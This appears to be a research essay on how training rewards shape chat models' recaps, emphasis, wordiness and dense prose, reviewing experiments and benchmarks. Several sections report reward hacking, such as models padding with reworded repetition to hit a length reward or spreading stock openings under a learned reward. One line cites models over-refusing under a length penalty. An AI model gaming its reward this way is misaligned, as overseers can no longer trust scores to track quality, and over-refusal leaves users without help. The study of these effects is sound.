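Nobody appears to have published a count of recaps at each training stage, although the checkpoints needed for one are public. A researcher could give the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 the same questions, each calling for an answer of several hundred words. Readers who didn't know which checkpoint had written each answer would mark every recap. They would mark declarative emphasis separately, since the two habits may arise at different stages.

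With about 300 answers from each checkpoint, a researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of answers that end with a recap. The researcher would also have to compare answers of similar length. Otherwise, a stage that only made answers longer could seem to have taught the model to repeat itself.

The base model needs particular care because it tends to copy the endings of example answers in its prompt. Qiu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using the same three examples with and without formatting. For recaps, the researcher could use one set of examples that end with a summary and another that stop after the last new point. If the base model wrote recaps about as often as the finished chatbot even when its examples had none, the recaps would probably come from pretraining.

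If recaps first became common at SFT, a researcher could next count them in the example answers. If recaps were about as common in the model's answers as in the examples, the model would probably be imitating the examples, and the researcher could then check which people or models had written them.

A rise in recaps after DPO would suggest that the preference pairs caused it. If the preferred answers contained more recaps than the rejected ones, the researcher could compare pairs of equal length to see whether the labels favoured recaps or only longer answers. Separating the pairs labelled by people from those labelled by an AI judge would then show whether people, the AI judge or both had that preference.

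## What happens when the reward is changed

If a reward makes a model write recaps, changing the reward should change how often it writes them. Researchers can test this fourth link in the explanation while keeping the model, the prompts and the training method the same. However, a penalty can remove recaps even if the original reward never encouraged them, so researchers also need to show that recaps become more common under the original reward.

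### Marking repetition separately from other faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, made both comparisons. They had T5-large, a small Google model, answer factual questions using Wikipedia passages. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the model answered about 3,350 more questions, and 15 workers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors in its answers.

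The workers first marked stretches of text that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then factual errors in the rest, and finally any missing information. Their instructions defined a stretch as repetitive if it repeated information from earlier in the answer, and workers had to supply the earlier text. This definition covers a recap in new words, which the checklist used by Hosking and colleagues might have missed.

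The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three groups of faults. The model for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence splits an answer at commas, semicolons and sentence endings, and gives each piece +1 if it looks sound and −1 if it looks faulty. The language model receives a separate reward for each piece, so training can discourage a closing recap without discouraging the good answer before it.

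As a baseline, the same workers also compared four answers to each question, and the researchers used these preferences for standard RLHF with a single score. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. The table shows the share of text in which the reward models detected no fault. The weight in the table applies to the reward for avoiding irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

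| Training | Pieces without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.3% | 74.9% |
| Standard RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% |
| Separate rewards, weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% |
| Separate rewards, weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| Separate rewards, weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% |

Standard RLHF made the answers more accurate but also more irrelevant or repetitive. When the workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions, they also found more irrelevant or repetitive text after standard RLHF than after SFT alone. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on human preferences can increase faults of this kind, which include recaps.

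This result doesn't show an increase in recaps, because Wu, Hu and colleagues don't count repetition separately from irrelevance. (Incoherence was rare, at about 1% of errors.) In one example, the question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The answer from the model trained with standard RLHF ends with a sentence giving the years in which Arthur Meighen led the Conservative Party. The model trained with separate rewards gives the same answer without that sentence, which is unnecessary but doesn't repeat anything. The human-written answers to these questions averaged only about 65 words, which left little need for a summary.

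Raising the reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made the answers about a third shorter. They had fewer irrelevant or repetitive pieces, but more factual errors and less complete information. The researchers suggest that the reward discourages the model from drawing on the passages for background. When they removed the reward and tested the model on another set of questions, the answers became 76% longer and the share of sound pieces fell from 51.6% to 24.9%.

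Most of this extra length seems to have come from copying, since the researchers report that the model took a lot of content from the passages. This qualifies the earlier inference that repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer. A model given a reliable source can add new facts with little risk of error, so it is more likely to pad with recaps when it has to supply the facts itself.

### Habits that grow until a penalty takes effect

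In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked habits during the training of a much newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it either to reply to counselling patients or to write short stories. The counselling reward model was based on clinical psychologists' judgments, and the story reward model was based on human preferences between stories.

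In one version of each experiment, the model trained on the reward model's score alone. In the other, a second language model read 32 recent answers every five training steps, looking for undesirable habits among those that had scored well. When it found one, it wrote a description, and an AI judge then checked every new answer for that habit:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the answer

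On the Bradley-Terry scale, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to cancel the advantage of a habit that raters prefer in 62% of pairs. A habit that raters favour more strongly could persist despite the penalty, and some of the most common habits did, at low rates.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the version with penalties, the share rose in the same way until a penalty for that opening took effect. This passes both parts of the test, because the habit grew under the original reward and the penalty curbed it. By the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies had at least one of the habits penalised in the other version. The average reply had more than four, compared with below two in the version with penalties.

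The habits also seem to have made the replies worse. On an independent counselling benchmark, the model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, although its reward kept rising. The model trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. At the end of training, the two models differed most on a score for natural replies that avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure.

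These results show that a learned reward can spread a verbal habit, but not that people liked the habit. The model trained on the story reward alone used the word "galactic" in nearly every story, and it is hard to believe that readers wanted that. A reward model can pick up an accidental association in its data, which training then exaggerates.

A reward model that scores each reply separately can't detect an overused opening such as "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the counselling experiment with conversations of up to four replies, and included the earlier replies in the reward model's input. Training on the reward alone still eventually lowered the benchmark score, and some of the same habits emerged. So giving a reward model the earlier replies may not be enough to make it penalise an ending that a user has already seen many times. Its training data would probably also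 need examples of people objecting to the repetition.

### Rewards for very long texts

The incentive to repeat should be strongest when a model has to write thousands of words. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, without SFT, to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They averaged three rewards, after adjusting them to a common scale:

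- A length reward, which is highest when the text falls within a suitable range. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words.
- A writing reward from a reward model trained on human-labelled preference pairs.
- A format reward, which checks that the model separates its planning from its answer and also penalises repeated content.

The researchers included the repetition penalty because a model can easily reach its target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. Under their formula, a 2,000-word answer to the essay request earns a length reward of 2,000/2,700, or 0.74. Adding 700 words of any kind raises this to 1.

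The penalty only partly worked. The model sometimes inserted slightly altered versions of earlier passages, which measures of overlapping words and sentences often failed to catch. This was a practical example of a theoretical weakness in Kim and Seo's formula, discussed earlier. Adding a system to detect repeated patterns reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

This is good evidence that a reward for length can cause reworded repetition, but Wu, Bai and colleagues report no run without the repetition penalty, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown. They also trained without a KL penalty, which may have made the repetition worse than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

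The writing reward also had side effects. The model began some texts with stock openings such as "Early morning" and added sophisticated terms that made its writing look expert. Both resemble declarative emphasis more than recaps do, because they make a text more impressive but no more informative. The reward model was trained on human labels, although those labels may not have favoured such terms.

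Some developers penalise length instead of detecting repetition directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty meant to keep long factual answers from becoming redundant. The penalty is zero up to a certain length, then rises steadily to 1 at the maximum. If it started at 800 tokens and the maximum were 1,000, a 900-token answer would receive a penalty of 0.5, whether it was full of distinct facts or padded. A 400-token answer with a recap would receive no penalty.

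### Written criteria in place of a preference score

A developer can also penalise recaps explicitly. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, using an AI judge to score each one against a rubric, or list of criteria. The judge awarded up to 100 points for strengths such as pacing and character, and subtracted up to 151 for ten kinds of fault. Two of these faults, over-summary and over-explanation, resemble the habit *StoryScope* found in AI narrators of stating a story's lesson.

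The list also includes overwrought language, which Rajendhran and colleagues added after noticing that models trained toward the rubric's strengths consistently wrote purple prose. An exaggerated style can therefore develop even when the immediate reward comes from written criteria and an AI judge, with no person choosing between answers. Some of the preferences of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may still come from human ratings.

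Subtracting points for faults created another problem, because a shorter story has fewer sentences in which to go wrong and so could score higher. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length. A story half as long as requested would keep about 71% of its reward, before a separate penalty for missing the target length.

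In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original Qwen model, most often mentioning their atmosphere, voice and scenes. This doesn't show that marking down over-summary worked, because the training also penalised repetition separately. It also included a human-written story alongside the model's five attempts at each prompt, so the model learned partly by imitation, which could have improved the stories too.

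A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues give this as a reason to keep using preference reward models. If a rubric requires a clear conclusion but has no criterion for repetition, an AI judge might reward a closing recap for meeting that requirement.

### When a length penalty raises confidence

Penalising one habit can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this by adding a length penalty to the training of Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model that had already been through post-training:

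reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value. They tested the models on general requests, trivia questions and multiple-choice questions. For each trivia answer, the model also had to state the probability that it was right, labelled "stated confidence" in the table.

| | Before this training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
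| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia answers that were correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice answers that were correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with no penalty. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15. Confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. The models' tendency to abandon answers when challenged by users, a form of sycophancy, did not change significantly.

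Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the score at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect.

The suggested reason is that hedges make answers longer. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty would further discourage hedging. The researchers did not check directly whether this happened. They also measured confidence as a number, which may not reflect how assertive the model's prose was.

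Training without the penalty did not raise stated confidence, which conflicts with the view that RLHF always makes models more confident. However, the training was short and the model's developers had already post-trained it, so much of any increase may have happened earlier.

The study did not measure repetition, but a penalty this strong should have discouraged recaps. A 25-word recap is about 33 tokens, so at λ = 8 it would lower the reward by 2.6. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, adding a recap would raise the total reward only if raters preferred the answer with the recap in more than 93% of pairs. However, training stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which left little room for a recap even without the penalty.

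### Why the side effects are hard to predict

A simplified model in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows where a side effect comes from. Suppose that the length, confidence and quality of the reference model's answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that one unit of any of them adds 1 to the reward. If developers remove the reward for length, the average of another feature changes by

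−ρ / β

where ρ is that feature's correlation with length among the reference model's answers. If confident answers tend to be slightly shorter, so that ρ is −0.1, average confidence rises by 0.1 standard deviations at β = 1 and by a full standard deviation at β = 0.1. Recaps make answers longer, so their correlation with length is probably positive and they should become rarer. But useful detail also makes answers longer, and removing the reward for length would reduce that as well.

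The correlations depend on the model being trained, so the same correction can help one model and harm another. The researchers prove that four models could give these different outcomes even if the corrected reward model gets identical results on every test that uses a fixed set of answers. Developers therefore have to examine what a model writes after training and measure more than the habit they tried to remove.

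One published correction for length bias estimates how scores rise with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. In a test on five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four of the newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher. Using the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem lowered accuracy with one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

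A more targeted method worked better. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity as it read verbose and concise correct solutions, then removed the average difference between the two sets of activity from the model's later calculations. In the test with 64 candidates, the change weakened the link between score and length among answers to the same general request in all five reward models, and improved the chosen answers for four of them.

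A length penalty can also have other side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study that used the same kind of penalty with other models and found that the remaining fault was that they were too cautious and refused too many requests. *Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias, and none measured confidence in the trained model's answers. A developer who used a length penalty to remove recaps could therefore make the remaining sentences more emphatic without noticing.

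### Changing the labels behind a reward

Most of these experiments changed the reward without changing the preference labels it was learned from, but Baldo and colleagues changed both. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each ranking a high-scoring counselling reply with none of the listed habits above a reply with at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model, retrained it, and used it to train the language model again.

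The benchmark score still rose and then fell, but the habits were mostly different from those in the first run. If the labels had no influence, the old habits should have returned. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the habits also varied somewhat between runs that used the original reward model. An AI judge decided which replies contained the habits, so the result suggests that labels matter but doesn't show what human raters prefer.

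An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. The original reward model picked the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs and the retrained one in 78.6%, yet the two rewarded different habits. Researchers could use the same procedure for recaps by adding pairs of answers that are identical except that the rejected one includes a recap. They would then have to count recaps in the trained model's answers and check whether a new habit had replaced them.

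## Denser prose from the models of 2026

Developers have replaced many of the models in the experiments described so far, and users have a newer complaint about AI prose. People who work with coding agents, which edit and run software on their own, have nicknamed the agents' style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes the style as short statements of complicated relationships, with expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". Newcomers find it hard to follow because each sentence contains so much. This is almost the opposite of repetition, so recaps may be a fault of older chatbots, although an answer can have cramped sentences and still end with a summary.

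### Extra text in short answers

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much chatbots write when a few words would do. Their test, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help", factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. An answer's score is the number of characters beyond that length:

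YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

"George Orwell" has 13 characters and "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so the second answer scores 12. The count leaves out formatting marks and any reasoning the model writes separately from its answer. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt.

The researchers published results for 76 models in January 2026. Overall scores ranged from 23 extra characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. The table shows some of these scores.

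| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 133 | 181 | 286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |

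Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models. Individual developers' models changed far more, some becoming wordier and others briefer. GLM's overall score fell by 95% in two updates, which supports Borisov and colleagues' view that wordiness depends more on post-training than on a model's size or ability.

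GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced most of their extra text in reply to unclear messages. The researchers' shortest answer to a row of dots is "Could you clarify your question?", but a longer reply that suggests a few things the user might want could be more helpful. GPT-5 was the briefest model on factual questions, with a median of 8.5 extra characters.

YapBench counts extra text of any kind, and most of the examples in the paper add facts instead of repeating them. DeepSeek V3.2's answer to "Who discovered penicillin?" adds facts and also repeats them. It names Alexander Fleming, then mentions a famous accident and the later work of other scientists. Several paragraphs describe the accident and the later work in detail, and a closing passage that begins with "In summary" covers them again. Borisov and colleagues chose this answer to illustrate wordiness, so it shows only that a model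 in use at the end of 2025 could still write a closing recap, even when the question needed only two words in reply.

### Constructions that slow readers

Clark and colleagues tested whether newer models overuse constructions known to slow readers. Nine of their 14 models were among the strongest available in September 2026 or close behind: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models, including two base models.

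The researchers used a program to find the grammatical links between the words in each sentence, then counted the features below. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | The pan the cook scrubbed | The order of the words is less usual |
| Verb made from a noun | Shelf the pan | The reader has to reinterpret a noun as a verb |
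| Inanimate subject with a verb meant for living things | The rust wants air | The reader expects a living subject |
| Three or more stacked nouns | Pan rust prevention oil | It is unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | The pan that you left in the sink after dinner rusted | The reader has to remember "pan" until "rusted" |
| Rare word pair | Seasoning debt | The second word is hard to predict |

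The study did not test the texts on readers. The claim that these features make text harder to read comes from earlier experiments that recorded people's reading times, eye movements or brain responses. One clause that Clark and colleagues quote, from Kimi K2.5, is "the job you hate", which few readers would find difficult. They acknowledge that such clauses are easier when the wording is common.

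Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations with a simulated user. The nine stronger models also fixed bugs in five public software projects and discussed the work with a simulated owner. All 14 models wrote essays on seven school assignments, for a total of 980 essays. The researchers compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with text from Stack Exchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

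All nine stronger models used rare word pairs more often than the students did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs meant for living things. Most also stacked more nouns and had longer dependencies than the human texts, and in conversation they more often left out "that". However, the human texts were only roughly comparable. The students were about 11 to 18 years old, and a skilled adult writer would probably use more rare word pairs. Film dialogue also rarely includes practical advice, such as how to rent a flat or choose a dog.

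A second comparison avoids this problem by using the models' own sentences. Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing without it. Rare word pairs, verbs made from nouns and object relative clauses without "that" became rarer for almost all the stronger models. Translation tends to remove unusual wording from any text, so part of this drop was expected. But the effect on word pairs was small or absent for the Llama models and the Olmo base model, which suggests that the stronger models' wording really was more unusual.

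The changes were generally smaller in the essays. Translation reduced dependency length in conversation and coding but not in essays, and stacked nouns in essays changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges encourage compression, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. The conventions of school essays may also have encouraged fuller sentences. Complaints about recaps mostly concern long answers to a single request, which resemble the essays more than the twelfth turn of a conversation, so the evidence for denser prose is weakest where recaps are most likely.

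The effect of translation was larger in Olmo's Instruct model than in its base model, and larger still in its Think model. By contrast, Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the study, scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight.

### Training for correct answers

Clark and colleagues start from the idea that human language balances ease for the speaker against ease for the listener. A base model learns this balance from human text. In RLHF, a rater who can't follow an answer is unlikely to prefer it. RLVR rewards a clear solution and an obscure one equally if both are correct. If the model can also hold only a limited amount of text, shorter wording has an advantage. The researchers link compression to RLVR rather than RLHF because human raters have tended to reward longer answers.

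They tested part of this explanation by training a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, and it could often choose between a longer and a shorter wording, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". The reward was

reward = (1 for a correct sentence in the right format, otherwise 0) − λ × tokens

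As λ rose, the model chose shorter wordings more often. Without a KL penalty, it left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every value of λ above zero, whereas people leave it out or keep it depending on the context. The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that". Of four other kinds of construction, only possessives changed ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty.

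The experiment gives stronger evidence that the length penalty causes compression than that the reward for correct answers does. When λ was zero and there was no KL penalty, some runs ended up strongly preferring the shorter wording and others the longer one, so rewarding correctness alone did not consistently favour denser wording.

Clark and colleagues could only infer the cause for the frontier models, because they could not observe the training of Claude or GPT-5.6. They call their experiment a proof of concept. The trend within the Olmo family also has other possible causes. For example, Olmo 3 Think may have copied the style of the reasoning models that wrote its SFT examples, before any reinforcement learning. Training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce brief text, since some reasoning models repeat whole statements as they work.

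Models were also writing dense prose before 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes a study in which earlier models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. Models with instruction training, such as ChatGPT, differed most from human writers. These models wrote dense sentences when human ratings were central to their training, so compression cannot simply have replaced repetition.

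### Would a length penalty remove recaps?

The formula for the optimum, which Clark and colleagues also use, shows how a length penalty would affect both habits. Leaving out "that" shortens the text by one token, so the penalty multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by exp(λ/β). A 25-word recap adds about 33 tokens, so the penalty divides the odds of a recap by exp(33λ/β).

Suppose a reference model leaves out "that" half the time and ends 20% of its answers with a recap. The table uses β = 0.04, the value in the Qwen experiment. In the last column, the reward also includes the slight preference for recaps from the earlier example, where raters choose the answer with a recap in 62% of pairs.

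| λ | "That" left out | Closing recaps, if raters are indifferent | Closing recaps, if raters slightly prefer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 56% | under 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 92% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A penalty too weak to change grammar much almost eliminates recaps if raters are indifferent to them. If raters slightly prefer recaps, the same penalty shortens sentences a little but leaves a recap in 95% of answers, so dense sentences don't prove that recaps have gone. Clark and colleagues measured features within sentences, and their counts wouldn't change if a model added a final paragraph repeating the rest.

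If recaps did become rarer as developers relied more on verifiable rewards, that would be weak evidence that a model's style depends on how it is rewarded, because developers can also remove a habit deliberately once enough people complain about it. It would also mean that the complaint about recaps applies to chatbots from a particular period.

### What developers say about length and style

Developers have given guidance against padding since at least InstructGPT. OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its default rules is "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which covers style among many other subjects.

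The companies describe their 2026 models as concise and clear. OpenAI's guide for developers describes GPT-5.5 as more concise and direct by default, and warns that developers of conversational products may need to ask for warmth. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 write more clearly than the previous generation. It adds that Sonnet 5.5 needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same work, but this total can include reasoning and code, so the answers people read may not be much shorter. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that Anthropic acknowledged communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5. Anthropic's account fits the fall in difficult constructions that Clark and colleagues found, though they don't know what caused it.

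These are companies' statements about their own products, and they concern length and clarity in general. A clear, concise answer can still end by repeating its main point.

### Stock phrases and endings in current models

Models still use emphasis. *AI Tells* (2026), an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, compares articles by ten models with human-written articles from before ChatGPT on nearly 10,000 matched topics. Claude Opus 5.5 used two phrases of declarative emphasis more often than people did, "this matters" at 116 times the human rate and "matters most" at 12 times. Ratios like these can make a rare phrase seem common, though. If people wrote "this matters" once in 2,000 articles, Opus 5.5 would write it about 116 times in the same amount of text.

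A confident tone is also more typical of some current models than others. Claude Opus 5.5 used "the most powerful" 24 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5.

Some habits faded quickly between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Graphite had Opus 5 score articles from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) gives average scores of 16.75 for Opus 5, 10.57 for Opus 5.5, 7.91 for Astra and 6.65 for the human articles. Claude's use of dashes fell from 2.92 to 0.015 per 1,000 words, far below the human rate. Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, suspects that developers are testing for well-known habits and training them away. If so, recaps could disappear the same way, without any broader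 change in what training rewards.

No one appears to have published a count of closing recaps in current models. Graphite comes closest, as it tracks 11 familiar features of AI writing, including "formulaic endings". Franzen reports only a combined figure for how well the 11 features distinguish Claude's articles from human ones. That figure was 53% lower for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 4, and 6% lower than for Opus 5. Endings may have changed more, less or not at all. A formulaic ending may also be something other than a recap, such as a prediction. The phrase "Looking ahead, the" appears in Opus 5.5's articles at 40 times the human rate.

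Graphite offers the articles for download, so a researcher could count their closing recaps. Comparing Opus 4 with Opus 5.5 on the same topics would show whether recaps became rarer along with Claude's other habits.
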